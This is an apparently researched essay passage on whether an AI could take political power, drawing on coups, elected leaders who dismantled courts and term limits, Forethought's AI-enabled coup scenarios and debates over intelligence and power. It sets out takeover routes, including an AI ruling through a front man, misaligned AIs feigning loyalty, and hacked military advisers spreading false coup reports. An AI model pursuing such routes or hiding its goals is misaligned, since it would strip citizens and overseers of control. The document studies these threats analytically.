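If a newly elected president tried to hand the country over to an AI, courts could strike down the decrees, legislators could refuse money, the president's own party could rebel, and term limits or the next election could end the arrangement. For the AI to gain lasting control, the president would have to remove these obstacles after taking office. Several elected leaders have removed such obstacles, mostly through steps that looked legal.

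Viktor Orbán's party won 53% of the vote in Hungary in 2010, which gave it two thirds of the seats, enough to change the constitution. Within about a year it had passed a new one without opposition votes. The party enlarged the Constitutional Court and filled the new places, lowered the retirement age for judges, which forced hundreds out, put its own people in charge of media regulation, and redrew the electoral districts. In 2014 it again won two thirds of the seats, with only 45% of the vote.

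Hugo Chávez won Venezuela's presidency in 1998 and called a referendum on electing an assembly to write a new constitution. His supporters won more than 90% of its seats with a much smaller share of the votes, and the assembly took over powers from Congress and the courts. In 2004 his allies added 12 judges to the 20 on the Supreme Court. A referendum in 2009 abolished his term limit.

Nayib Bukele moved faster in El Salvador. His party won a two-thirds majority in 2021, and the new legislature dismissed the attorney general and the five judges of the constitutional chamber on its first day. The replacement judges ruled that he could run for a second consecutive term, although earlier judges had read the constitution as forbidding it. He won by a huge margin in 2024, and the legislature abolished term limits the following year.

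All three leaders were popular and had large majorities, so the arithmetic of the close election is somewhat misleading. An AI that won by switching 50,001 votes would have a president whom half the country had voted against, and probably a legislature that could block him. But in Hungary and Venezuela, a modest lead in votes became an overwhelming lead in seats, so the AI might look for a country whose electoral system gives winners a disproportionate share of seats.

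The second stage can also fail. Poland's Law and Justice party won a majority in 2015, took control of the constitutional court and turned public television into its mouthpiece. But it never had enough seats to change the constitution, and it lost its majority in 2023. Even success can take years, as it did for Chávez, who needed ten to get rid of his term limit. An AI could draft the necessary laws overnight and find every loophole in the old ones, but it couldn't make elections come sooner.

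Vladimiro Montesinos is perhaps the closest human precedent for an AI wielding power behind an elected leader. He effectively ran Peru's intelligence service under President Alberto Fujimori in the 1990s, and bribed judges, legislators and the owners of television channels while Fujimori appeared in public. He filmed many of the payments, which gave him leverage over the recipients. In September 2000, a small cable channel he hadn't bribed aired a video of him paying an opposition congressman, and Fujimori's government collapsed within about two months.

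A front man can also get rid of the person behind him. The businessman Boris Berezovsky used his television channel to help Vladimir Putin win the Russian presidency in March 2000. They fell out within months, and by the end of 2000 Berezovsky had left the country and was losing control of the channel. If an AI helped its president remove courts and rivals, each removal would also leave him freer to switch the AI off, unless he could no longer govern without it.

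## Could an AI use violence without an army of its own?

Without an army of its own, an AI would have to rely on people to fight for it, as most rulers do. Franklin Roosevelt, who used a wheelchair, commanded about 12 million soldiers and sailors by the last year of his life. But the philosopher David Hume observed in 1741 that the governed are always stronger than their rulers, so "the governors have nothing to support them but opinion". If an AI governed through an elected president, the army could still remove them both.

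Whether a soldier obeys an order depends mostly on what he expects the other soldiers to do. If he expects everyone else to obey, he will usually obey too, because the others would arrest him if he refused. If the whole army expected the order to fail, it would fail. An AI could therefore command violence without any physical strength, provided soldiers believed that others would carry out its orders or those of its front man. Coups are the best evidence of how people have created that belief and how often they have failed to create it.

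### Coups as guessing games

Most of the officers whom the political scientist Naunihal Singh interviewed in Ghana told him that their political beliefs had little to do with the side they took in a coup. They wanted to be on the winning side, for their own sake and for their soldiers'. In *Seizing Power* (2014), Singh rejected some writers' view of a coup as an election in which only officers vote, as Orbach (2017) explains in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*. He also rejected the view that a coup is a small battle, which the better organised side wins. Both sides want to rule the country, so they avoid wrecking it with heavy fighting.

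Game theorists call this a coordination problem. Suppose an army has 100 commanders, and each will join a coup if he expects more than half of the others to join. If they all expect about 40 to join, nobody does, and the coup collapses. If they all expect about 60, everybody joins, even though their weapons and opinions are the same as in the first case.

This is why plotters rush to the television station. In Singh's account, they should use the broadcast to announce that they have already won and that the rest of the army is with them, rather than to explain their cause. The announcement may become true if enough officers believe it, which Singh calls "making a fact", according to a review in Australian Outlook. A public broadcast works better than a private message because each commander also knows that the others have heard it. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this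 first* notes that Singh took this point from the political scientist Michael Chwe's work on common knowledge.

A side with less force can win by convincing people that its opponents are weak. In August 1991, senior Soviet officials detained President Mikhail Gorbachev and tried to take power. They had far more force than Boris Yeltsin, who was resisting them from the Russian parliament. But Yeltsin's side convinced the public and the army that the plotters were feeble old men whose troops were deserting them. The plotters became so unsure of their soldiers that they cancelled the attack on the parliament, and the coup soon collapsed.

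An AI that ran an army's communications, or advised its officers, could influence what every commander believed about the others. In one scenario from Forethought, a few officers hack the AI adviser that most of the military uses, so that it tells everyone at once that a coup has broad support and has already succeeded. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes* (2026), a handbook for American officials, advises treating information as a battlefield during a coup, partly because AI helps produce and spread false reports.

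However, the failed 2016 coup in Turkey suggests that controlling communications is much harder than it used to be. The rebels seized a major television station and broadcast to the nation, but President Erdoğan was still free and addressed the country through a mobile phone. Crowds surrounded the tanks, and all the main opposition parties condemned the coup. Orbach concludes that Singh's emphasis on the broadcast is out of date, and The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* raises the same objection. Singh has called Turkey a textbook failure, because a coup has to look inevitable (WNYC Studios' *Breaking news consumers handbook military coup edition*). That explanation is consistent with his theory, but it also means that capturing one station achieves little in a country where phones are common.

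An AI might control far more channels than the Turkish rebels did. But officers who know that AI can fake a voice or a video may stop trusting what they see and hear. In Gabon, some opponents of President Ali Bongo, who had suffered a stroke, thought his televised address for New Year 2019 was an AI-generated fake. About a week later, soldiers seized the state radio station and cited the address as one of their reasons. The coup failed within hours, and later analysis found no sign that anyone had altered the video. If officers believe only what they have seen in person, an AI will struggle as much as anyone else to convince them that a coup has already succeeded.

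### How often do coups succeed?

About half of coup attempts since 1950 have succeeded. *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) counts 457 attempts, of which 227 (49.7%) succeeded. It defines a coup as an illegal and open attempt by the military or other members of the state elite to remove the person in charge. An attempt counts as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days, which is far less than a permanent takeover would require. *Coups and regimes* reports a later total from the same data of 491 attempts since 1950, about half of them successful.

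An AI that tried to take over a powerful country shouldn't expect the same odds. Powell and Thyne leave out plots that never reached an open attempt. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, which defines coups differently and starts in 1945, lists 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies. The success rate is 54% for attempts, but only 41% when the conspiracies are included. No dataset can count plots that were abandoned before anyone noticed them.

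The plotters also chose when to act. *When Coups Win* (Capozza, 2026) argues that they move as soon as their chances justify the risk of execution. The success rate of coups therefore reflects how much risk plotters will accept much more than how weak governments are. If this is right, we can't infer an AI's chances from the human average. An AI that didn't mind losing a few copies of itself might try at much worse odds, while a patient one might wait for better odds.

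More than two thirds of the 457 coup attempts that Powell and Thyne counted were in Africa and the Americas. Only 12 were in Europe, and four of those succeeded. Coups have been rare in long-established democracies, so there is very little evidence about how one would go in a country like the United States.

A coup doesn't need many soldiers. Sixty troops deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and ten carried out Ghana's coup of 1981, according to figures Forethought cites. The leader's rank seems to matter more than the number of troops. Singh found that coups led by senior generals are the most likely to succeed, because generals have the connections to make a coup's success look certain. *Coup leaders* (Eschenauer-Engler and Herre, 2026) found that soldiers led most coups between 1950 and 2020, that high-ranking officers were the largest group of leaders, and that civilians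 led only a few. An AI has no rank, so it would probably have to work through a general.

### What does killing a leader change?

*For FAI* listed killing enemies among the "less magical" ways for an AI to take control. Attempts to kill national leaders usually fail, and the consequences of success are hard to predict. *Hit or Miss?* (Jones and Olken, 2007) collected 298 attempts between 1875 and 2004. The attackers used their weapons in 251 of them, and 59 leaders died.

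People often try to kill leaders when a country is already in crisis, so comparing the country before and after an assassination would mislead. Jones and Olken instead compared attempts that killed the leader with serious attempts that failed, assuming that luck made the difference. In 1939, for example, Hitler left a Munich beer hall 13 minutes before a bomb went off that would probably have killed him. He had a train to catch because bad weather had stopped him from flying home.

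Countries were 13 percentage points more likely to move to democracy after an autocrat was assassinated than after an attempt failed. Later changes of leader were also 19 points more likely to follow the country's rules. These effects lasted at least ten years. Killing the leader of a democracy had no comparable effect. Successful assassinations also made small conflicts worse, and there was weaker evidence that they ended large wars sooner.

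Failed attempts seemed to have small effects in the opposite direction from successful ones, and were about three times as common. Someone planning an assassination could therefore expect a lot of instability but, on average, little movement towards or away from democracy.

An AI might be better than human assassins at killing people, but it would still have to deal with what followed. In a democracy, a successor takes over under the same laws, so the AI would gain only if it preferred the successor. Killing an autocrat seems a poor way to install another one, though Jones and Olken excluded killings by people trying to seize power themselves, and those would be the closest precedent. Gavrilo Princip, who shot the heir to the Austrian throne in 1914, wanted to free the South Slavs from Austrian rule. They got their own state four years later, but only after a world war that Princip hadn't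 planned and that ended after his death.

### Soldiers who cannot refuse

Plotters have always needed other people to cooperate, or at least stay out of the way. Forethought examined what would happen if machines replaced those people in its 2025 report on AI-enabled coups. Forethought believes that people's reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders has been a crucial check on power throughout history.

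Refusal to follow orders is an unreliable check. In 1973, President Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating him. The attorney general and his deputy both refused and left office. The third official in line carried out the order, although the outcry helped end Nixon's presidency. In 1989, the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing. The authorities imprisoned him, and his troops went without him. Still, the plotters of the 1991 Soviet coup called off their attack because they expected soldiers to refuse. Commanders of an obedient robot army wouldn't have to worry about refusal or solve a coordination problem.

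Forethought sees three sources of danger. Leaders could openly demand AIs that obey them above everyone else. Someone could give AIs a secret loyalty, as the CEO does in Kastner's story. Or a few people could keep the most capable AIs to themselves. Forethought describes four ways in which these dangers could lead to a military coup:

1. The army gives one person too much authority over its machines. A head of state insists on robots that obey him, and in a crisis the army deploys them without settling what they should do if his orders are illegal.
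2. The machines are secretly loyal to someone outside the chain of command, such as the head of the company whose AI helped to design them.
3. Someone with far better hacking abilities than everyone else takes control of some of the machines and disables others. This would be easier if most of them shared the same software.
4. Someone builds a new force quickly and secretly, with AI doing both the design and the manufacturing, so that there are no workers to report it.

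The first three routes require an army that has already handed much, though not all, of its fighting to autonomous machines. These routes might fit within Mowshowitz's rules, since those allow ordinary human research. The fourth would break the rules because it depends on a burst of new weapons technology.

Forethought also expects AI to help with older kinds of coup, which need no robots. A head of state could use AI to find gaps in the constitution, watch opponents, and enforce laws selectively against them. Governments rarely use many of their legal powers because they lack the staff, and AI could do that work. It could also replace the officials who now stall or leak to the press.

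### What if the AI is the plotter?

The plotters in the report are people: heads of AI companies, heads of state and military officials. But Forethought mentions that someone might stage a coup with misaligned AIs that were only pretending to be loyal, as in the darker version of Kastner's story. The coup might well succeed until the AIs took power for themselves.

An AI acting for itself would find some of this easier. Nobody would have to give it a secret loyalty, because it would already have a hidden goal. It also wouldn't have to persuade anyone to give it exclusive access to its own abilities.

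An AI would lack authority, though. A president can tell the army that its robots must obey the commander-in-chief, a demand with some legal basis. An AI holds no office and can't openly ask for obedience, so it would need a front man or forged orders. It would also find it hard to keep allies. Capozza argues that a reputation for savagery helps plotters up to a point, but that nobody wants to join a group that is too frightening. An AI might have no use for humans after the coup, so its allies could become too frightened to stay as soon as they understood that it was in charge.

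Some of Forethought's safeguards would work less well against a misaligned AI than against a human. Forethought recommends training AIs to follow the law and to refuse to help with coups. That could stop a human who depends on AI, but if the AI itself is plotting, the training has already failed. Forethought also recommends buying military AI from several companies and making sure that no one person can direct enough of it to stage a coup. These measures would still protect a country from a misaligned AI, as long as the different companies' AIs didn't cooperate.

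### How far had military automation gone by late 2026?

Militaries have used some autonomous weapons for decades. Ships carry guns that can detect and shoot down incoming missiles without waiting for a human, who would be too slow. In the war in Ukraine, both sides have used drones that lock on to a target, usually one a person has chosen, and fly the last stretch by themselves if jamming cuts off the pilot. None of these weapons could arrest a cabinet or guard a television station, so they are much more limited than the robot soldiers in Forethought's scenarios.

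AI that advises commanders may matter sooner, because coups depend on what officers believe. In 2025 NATO bought a version of the Maven Smart System, software that combines intelligence from many sources and helps officers pick targets. The Israeli magazine +972 reported in 2024 that Israel's army had used a program called Lavender to identify suspected militants in Gaza, and that officers sometimes spent only about 20 seconds on each name before approving an attack. The army denied that a machine was choosing its targets. If the report is accurate, a human can formally approve a decision that software has mostly made.

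Governments have made several promises about human control of weapons, but few are binding. Since 2012, American policy has required weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it doesn't require a person to approve every attack. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

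In June 2026, Ferguson still saw little sign of an AI arms control agreement between the United States and China (*Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, 2026). Donald Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen that November. Afterwards, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reported that no written statement released after the talks included this.

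Efforts to agree a treaty went no better. Countries met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 to discuss what Travers described as a possible basis for future rules on autonomous weapons (*Regulating 'Killer Robots'*, 2026). Halfway through, 98 states supported a legally binding agreement, according to Stop Killer Robots (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). But the conference ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty, because the United States and Russia opposed one (JURIST, *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons*, 2026). These talks work by consensus, so a few countries can block what most others want.

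Even a strong promise of human control might not prevent a coup, because a president who used robots to close down parliament would be a human in full control of his weapons. To prevent that, several people would have to share control, but the Geneva talks were not about how a country divides command at home. Campaigners want a treaty mainly to protect civilians, and Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) warned before the conference that failure would leave them dangerously exposed.

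### Loyalty, rival forces, strikes and nuclear weapons

As long as armies consist mostly of people, an AI would have to deal with their loyalties. Singh thinks ideology hardly matters in a coup, but Orbach disagrees, with two good examples. In February 1936, junior officers led more than a thousand Japanese soldiers into central Tokyo and murdered several political and military leaders. Some senior generals sympathised, and undecided officers were starting to think the rebels would win. Then the emperor, whom even the rebels considered divine, ordered the army to crush the revolt, and support for it disappeared. When German officers tried to overthrow Hitler in July 1944, both sides assumed that ordinary soldiers would not follow the plotters while he was alive. The coup collapsed once it became clear that he was still alive.

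These cases fit the coordination theory better than Orbach suggests, since every officer could predict what the others would do from their loyalty to the emperor. They do show that a plotter can't make soldiers expect whatever it likes of each other. An AI would struggle to turn soldiers against a leader they revered. But if that leader was its front man, the same loyalty would protect the AI.

Many governments also keep rival armed services, partly so that none of them can seize power alone. In Kenya in 1982, members of the air force took over the radio station and announced that they had overthrown the government. The army stayed loyal and defeated them within a day. An AI would have to win over or paralyse several services at once. This protection would be weaker if the services all relied on the same AI for advice.

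Soldiers can turn against the new rulers too. General Abdourahamane Tchiani seized power in Niger in 2023, saying the elected president had failed to defeat jihadist rebels. The violence got worse under his rule. On 29 August 2026, soldiers fought Tchiani's forces in the capital for several hours before the government regained control. The mutineers included troops from the front line, where losses had been heavy (allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026)). An AI that ruled through a general would also have to keep his army content, at least until machines could replace the soldiers.

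Civilians can sometimes defeat a coup by refusing to work. In March 1920, right-wing troops occupied Berlin and the German government fled. Workers began a general strike, civil servants refused to carry out the new rulers' orders, and the coup collapsed after four days. Singh's cases suggest that civilians rarely determine whether a coup succeeds, but most of his detailed evidence comes from Ghana. Forethought expects strikes to become less effective once AI can do the strikers' jobs.

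A coup captures only one country, and nine countries have nuclear weapons. If an AI had an even chance in each of the nine, and the attempts were independent, it would have a 1 in 512 chance of capturing them all. The real odds would probably be better, since the attempts wouldn't be independent. It also might not need all nine. Forethought argues that a coup in the country that leads in AI could eventually give the plotters control of the rest of the world, through faster economic growth, by keeping powerful AI from other countries, or with new weapons as decisive as nuclear ones. Mowshowitz's rules exclude the new weapons. Without them, the other nuclear-armed states could still threaten to retaliate if the AI's country attacked them. But if the AI's country also had nuclear weapons, the risk of retaliation would give those states a reason not to invade and remove the AI.

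## Does greater intelligence bring greater political power?

People who expect an AI to win power often point out that humans have already done it. *Slightly super persuasion will do* describes a conversation in which a friend objected that societies resist anyone who tries to take them over. The author replied by naming powerful people from history and saying "if he could do it so can an ASI!" (an artificial superintelligence). Hitler, Lenin and Napoleon took over states, and Hernán Cortés and Francisco Pizarro took over empires. All of them had human brains, so something that planned better than any of them and never slept should be able to do at least as well.

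The post adds that a dictator's power would be enough for an AI. Stalin could order his subjects to build an atomic bomb, so a front man for the AI with similar power could order people to build the data centres and robots that would let it manage without them.

Alexander's lower bound was based mainly on Hitler's skill as a speaker. This argument is based on everything the conquerors did, so its strength depends on how much of each success was due to the person credited with it.

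### Lenin in 1917

In January 1917 Lenin, who was 46 and living in Zurich, told a meeting of young socialists that his generation might not live to see the coming revolution. He had spent most of the previous 17 years in exile, leading a faction of Russian revolutionaries.

Less than eight weeks later the tsar abdicated, and Lenin had nothing to do with it. The First World War had killed well over a million Russian soldiers, the capital was short of bread, and the troops who were supposed to stop the protests joined them. Lenin could get home only because the German government, which wanted Russia out of the war, let him cross Germany by train.

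His skill mattered after that. Most other socialist leaders were willing to work with the new Provisional Government. Lenin wanted his party, the Bolsheviks, to oppose it, end the war and give power to the soviets, the councils that workers and soldiers had elected. The party's committee in the capital voted against him by 13 to 2, but within weeks he had won the party over. As the war dragged on, the Bolsheviks were the best-known party that didn't share the blame for it.

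Lenin's bid for power nearly failed in July 1917, when an armed protest by Bolshevik supporters collapsed, the government ordered his arrest, and he fled to Finland. General Lavr Kornilov then sent troops towards the capital, and the frightened government let the Bolsheviks arm workers to defend it. Soon afterwards the Bolsheviks had a majority in the capital's soviet.

In October Lenin persuaded the party's central committee to vote 10 to 2 for an uprising. One of the two opponents published his objections in a newspaper, but the uprising still succeeded, because hardly any soldiers would fight for the government. Leon Trotsky, who organised it, later doubted that he could have talked the party leaders into it without Lenin.

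Lenin was probably necessary for the Bolshevik takeover, but he also needed the war, the Germans, Kornilov and Trotsky. The Bolsheviks won only about a quarter of the vote in a national election a few weeks later. They closed the new assembly by force and fought a civil war for about three years to keep power. In early 1923, after a series of strokes, Lenin dictated a note asking his colleagues to remove Stalin from his post, but Stalin stayed in office.

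### Cortés in Mexico

Cortés sailed from Cuba in 1519 with about 500 soldiers and 16 horses, against the governor's orders. Two years later he had destroyed the Aztec Empire, which ruled millions of people.

Cortés was lucky with interpreters. One of his men had learned Maya after a shipwreck, and a local ruler gave him an enslaved woman, Malintzin, who spoke both Maya and the Aztecs' language. Cortés made good use of what they told him. He learned that many peoples hated paying tribute to the Aztecs, and after several battles he allied with the most determined of them, the Tlaxcalans. When he reached the capital, Tenochtitlan, he took the emperor Moctezuma hostage.

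In 1520 the governor of Cuba sent a larger force under Pánfilo de Narváez to arrest Cortés, who defeated it in a night attack and recruited most of the survivors. While he was away, his deputy massacred Aztec nobles at a festival, and the city's people rose against the Spaniards, who fled, losing hundreds of men.

The conquest might have ended there, but smallpox brought by the Europeans killed a large part of Tenochtitlan's population, including Moctezuma's successor. In 1521 about 900 Spaniards returned with tens of thousands of local allies, and the city fell after a siege of nearly three months. The Tlaxcalans could reasonably have thought they were using Cortés to defeat their old enemy. Within a few years the Spanish crown had taken the government away from Cortés.

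Writers on AI like the story of Cortés because a few hundred strangers brought down an empire. But the strangers had steel swords, cannon and horses, which the Aztecs could not make or breed, and they carried a disease to which the Aztecs had no immunity. Much of what helped Cortés would count as magic under Mowshowitz's rules, which deny the AI any new technology. His diplomacy still applies, because he was an outsider with few troops who found out who hated whom and got one side to do most of the fighting. Lenin is a better precedent for the restricted argument, because his opponents had the same technology and far more soldiers.

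### The ones who failed

Men with similar skills and weapons often failed elsewhere. Hernando de Soto was with Pizarro in 1532 when 168 Spaniards captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa at the end of a civil war. In 1539 de Soto landed in Florida with about 600 men. He wandered for three years, conquered nothing and died of a fever beside the Mississippi. Narváez had tried to conquer Florida in 1528, and four of the roughly 300 men he led inland made it back to Spanish territory.

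Hitler's rise depended heavily on circumstances. His talents hardly changed between 1928 and July 1932, but the Depression struck Germany and his party's share of the vote rose from 2.6% to 37%. Even then, he became chancellor only after conservative politicians, who thought they could control him, persuaded the president to appoint him. Napoleon also needed help during his coup of 1799, when he lost his composure in front of shouting deputies and his brother had to rally the troops.

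*Slightly super persuasion will do* accepts that most people who want to become dictators fail, but argues that luck can't fully explain why some succeed. Hitler and Lenin openly wanted power and wrote about their plans years before carrying them out. Such a calculating desire for power is rare in the general population but much more common among dictators, so it must have helped them.

This is right, but it doesn't mean that the ambitious usually succeed. Suppose that in a population of a billion, one person in 10,000 has this kind of ambition, or 100,000 people. If 50 people become dictators and half of them have the trait, then someone with the trait is about 10,000 times as likely to become a dictator as someone without it. Yet only 25 of the 100,000 succeed, or one in 4,000. Any trait can look decisive if we study only the winners. Coups are unusual in that we have a fairly good count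 of the failures.

### Are some political problems too hard for any mind?

Several arguments about AI risk conclude that humans would lose control of an AI simply because it was much more intelligent than they are. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of how speakers on both sides of the debate reason, describes the argument that a vastly more intelligent being can model, predict and exploit less intelligent ones, so humans could neither control it nor bargain with it. In *Can a Paperclip Maximizer Overthrow the CCP?*, the political commentator Richard Hanania doubts that such prediction is possible, though he calls himself a novice on AI and says his confidence is low.

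Hanania thinks most problems are either too easy or too hard for extra intelligence to help. Nobody needs to be brilliant to understand that 5 × 5 = 25. For harder problems, he doubts that a person with an IQ of 160 would have a better plan for bringing democracy to China than a person with an IQ of 120. He also thinks no amount of intelligence could get Xi Jinping to resign, move to America and dream of playing for the Kansas City Chiefs. He argues that we overrate intelligence because we pay attention to the narrow range of things that some people can do and others can't.

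He applies this to overthrowing the Communist Party. Computers mastered chess by playing enormous numbers of games, which worked because a simulated game of chess is a real game of chess. A simulation of China is only a guess at how the country behaves, so the AI would have to test it on the real country, which it can't do freely without already being in control. The number of relationships also grows faster than the number of people. Three people form 3 pairs, six form 15, and China's 1.4 billion form about a billion billion.

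The AI could instead improvise, outwitting people as it encountered them. But Hanania points out that each step would be harder than the last. An AI that could fool a few engineers might not be able to fool a government, and the longer the takeover took, the more time people would have to adapt or build other AIs. A clever AI might realise this and decide to run the paperclip company well rather than attempt a takeover.

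Hanania's readers changed his mind on part of this. One compared the problem to driving from Los Angeles to New York. A driver heads roughly north-east and avoids whatever is about to hit the car, without predicting what thousands of other motorists will do. Hanania admitted that his argument from complexity "seems wrong now", mainly in response to the point that killing everyone is easier than controlling them. That point matters less here, because his readers' favourite method was an engineered virus, and Mowshowitz's rules exclude synthetic biology. The comparison with driving still applies to politics, though, because politicians succeed without a complete model of their country.

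The Chinese Communist Party's own history complicates Hanania's argument. The party had about 50 members at its first congress in 1921, and the government nearly destroyed it in the 1930s. Then a Japanese invasion weakened the government, and the party won a civil war in 1949. Humans were therefore able to overthrow a Chinese government, although it took 28 years and a foreign invasion. The party now has much better surveillance than the government it overthrew, and it faces no rival army. An AI might find it easier to become indispensable to the party's leaders than to overthrow them.

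### How far ahead can anyone plan?

The computer scientists Barak and Edelman make a more precise version of this objection in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*. They expect AI to excel at short-term work, such as designing a bridge or writing a program. They expect it to have much less advantage in long-term strategy, which nobody can judge with confidence until someone has tried it. They argue that societies are chaotic, meaning that small differences now can lead to large ones later, so beyond some point even the best forecaster does no better than a rule of thumb.

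A simplified example shows why better information helps less and less. Suppose the errors in a political forecast double every month. A forecaster whose initial errors are 1,000 times smaller than a rival's can see about ten months further ahead, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Making the errors another 1,000 times smaller adds only ten more months. Nobody could plan a 20-year takeover in detail this way, but a plotter who could see even ten months further than everyone else would have an enormous political advantage, and could update the forecast every day.

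Barak and Edelman also have some evidence about people. They cite the scores of Swedish men on the army's cognitive tests, measured in standard deviations above the average:

| Occupation | Average score | Annual earnings (kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Mayors | +0.6 | 679,000 |
| Members of parliament | +0.7 | 802,000 |
| Heads of companies with 250 or more employees | +0.85 | 1,926,000 |
| Medical doctors | +1.2 | 640,000 |

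A typical mayor scored higher than about 73% of men, and a typical doctor higher than about 88%. Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scorers. They also note that companies pay their chief executives so much that they would presumably hire more intelligent ones if doing so helped.

This is decent evidence that high test scores aren't what mainly distinguishes human leaders. But it is weak evidence about an AI. The tests don't measure how well a man reads people or how badly he wants power, and a superintelligence would by definition excel at reading people. The scores also cover only the human range, and we wouldn't learn much about how humans compare with chimpanzees by checking whether the smartest chimpanzee leads the troop.

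Barak and Edelman think the relevant contest is between an AI with long-term plans and humans helped by short-term AI. This assumes that the humans can trust their helpers. In Kastner's story, the oversight committee relies on advice from Agent-4, which is working for the CEO. Barak and Edelman's essay also dates from the time of GPT-3. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan accepted in 2026 that AI agents can work on some tasks for very long periods without getting stuck. Building software for days still falls far short of carrying out a political strategy over years. A reader of Barak and Edelman's essay made the stronger point that an AI doesn't need an advantage in every kind of long-term plan, because one plan that works would be enough.

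### Power comes from other people

Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, thinks that people who fear a takeover have confused intelligence with power. In his view, if intelligence means the ability to achieve your goals in many areas, then Donald Trump and Xi Jinping are among the most intelligent people alive, and Stalin may have been the most intelligent ever. If it means skill with abstract ideas, powerful people don't have an unusual amount of it, and physicists, who do, don't run the world.

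Patel argues that power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work with you. In his view, Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the American government legitimate. Patel doesn't deny that a machine could have Trump's skills and drives. He says only that companies are making AI smarter at tasks such as coding, which has little to do with those skills and drives.

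This is a good objection to the idea that a brilliant programmer would automatically become a brilliant politician. It is weaker against the restricted argument, which assumes the AI is already better than humans at dealing with people. But even that AI would need a front man to supply the authority.

Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish what an AI can do from what it has the power to do. Kapoor argued on a Carnegie Endowment podcast that even a capable system can wield power in the real world only if people and institutions make certain choices. In his slides for *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan writes that computing power is only one of the limits on human ability. It limits people at chess, but medical researchers lack knowledge that nobody has yet, and writing has its own limits. He thinks most tasks aren't like chess. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on LessWrong, disputes their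 predictions about how good AI will become at forecasting and persuasion.

Kapoor is surely right that people would have to make choices, but they don't have to understand what they are choosing. Someone who gives an AI access to a company's accounts to save on staff has made such a choice. An AI taking over through a front man would do so largely by getting people to make choices like this.

Many of Patel's critics think he should have compared AI with an organisation rather than a person. Authority matters so much because one person can't run a country alone, but they pointed out that one AI can be a whole organisation, since it can copy itself and share what it learns. One reader imagined thousands of copies that combined a physicist's understanding with Trump's feel for people. Patel's own evidence suggests that intelligence helps groups more than individuals. He notes that a person's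 IQ is only modestly linked to their income, while a country's average IQ is strongly linked to how well the country does. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor, but Britain, which had many people like him, built a global empire. Patel therefore expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in ordinary business. That would also give AI a great deal of power if the firms stopped answering to humans.

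A company has taken over a country before. The English East India Company started trading in India in the early 1600s, and two centuries later it governed much of the subcontinent with an army of about 200,000, most of them Indians. Its directors ran it from London by letters that took months to arrive, so they had less physical presence in India than an AI with a video link would have. But the takeover took a long time, and the company had warships and the support of a government. Parliament gradually took control of the company and ended its rule in India in 1858.

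The economist Glen Weyl believes superintelligence has been here for thousands of years, in collective forms such as corporations, democracies and religions, according to Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025). If so, the comparison between an AI and an organisation also applies to the governments and armies the AI would be up against. It would need to be better than they are, as well as better than any one person.

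### An efficient market for power

The friend in *Slightly super persuasion will do* said there is mostly "an efficient market for power". In an efficient financial market, nobody can find obviously cheap shares, because other traders have already bought them. Likewise, if there were an easy way to gain influence, ambitious people would already be using it, and everyone else would have learned to resist it.

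Charles Coughlin, a Catholic priest in Michigan, was one of the first people to use radio for mass politics. In the 1930s his broadcasts reached an estimated 30 million Americans, but the presidential candidate he backed in 1936 got only about 2% of the vote. In 1939, when he was praising fascism and attacking Jews, the broadcasters' association adopted rules against selling airtime to controversial speakers, and within about a year he was off the air. The rules worked, but they came after he had spent most of a decade building an audience.

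Someone with an unusual skill can beat even an efficient market. The Medallion Fund, run by mathematicians and scientists, reportedly made about 66% a year before fees from 1988 to 2018, while most professional investors failed to beat the market. But it has stayed at around $10 billion and pays out its profits, because its methods would stop working with much more money. A superhuman politician's methods might similarly work while they are used on a small scale and go unnoticed, but fail once whole governments react to them.

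One reader of the post thought AI might spread power more evenly, because if it made everyone more persuasive, many more people would compete for influence. That could happen if everyone had equally good AI, but the takeover argument concerns an AI better than the ones other people have.

### Backing many candidates and waiting for a crisis

*Slightly super persuasion will do* gives two replies to the claim that dictators were lucky. An AI could back many front men at once, give more help to those who made progress, and drop the others. It could also wait for a crisis, as Lenin did, or cause one.

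If an AI backed 100 front men, each with an independent 1% chance of taking over a country, there would be a 63% chance that at least one succeeded (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). By the same arithmetic, if each had a 1% chance of exposing the AI, there would be a 63% chance that at least one did. In practice the attempts wouldn't be independent, since a scandal over one AI-backed politician would make people suspicious of others.

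Germany tried something like this in the First World War, when it backed rebels and revolutionaries in its enemies' territory. It shipped weapons to Irish nationalists, but the Royal Navy intercepted them, and the British hanged Roger Casement, who had arranged the deal. The plots it supported against British rule in India failed. It also sent a telegram offering Mexico an alliance against the United States, which the British intercepted and which helped bring the Americans into the war. Germany had the most success with Lenin, whose government signed a treaty in March 1918 that took Russia out of the war and gave up a huge amount of territory. But Germany lost the war eight months later, and Lenin's government cancelled the treaty and encouraged revolution in Germany.

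Germany's experience with Lenin supports the idea that someone who backs enough candidates can benefit when an unlikely one succeeds. It also suggests that finding a winner is easier than controlling him afterwards. An AI might keep more control over its front man than Germany kept over Lenin, because the front man could still need its advice every day, while Lenin needed little more than a train and some money.

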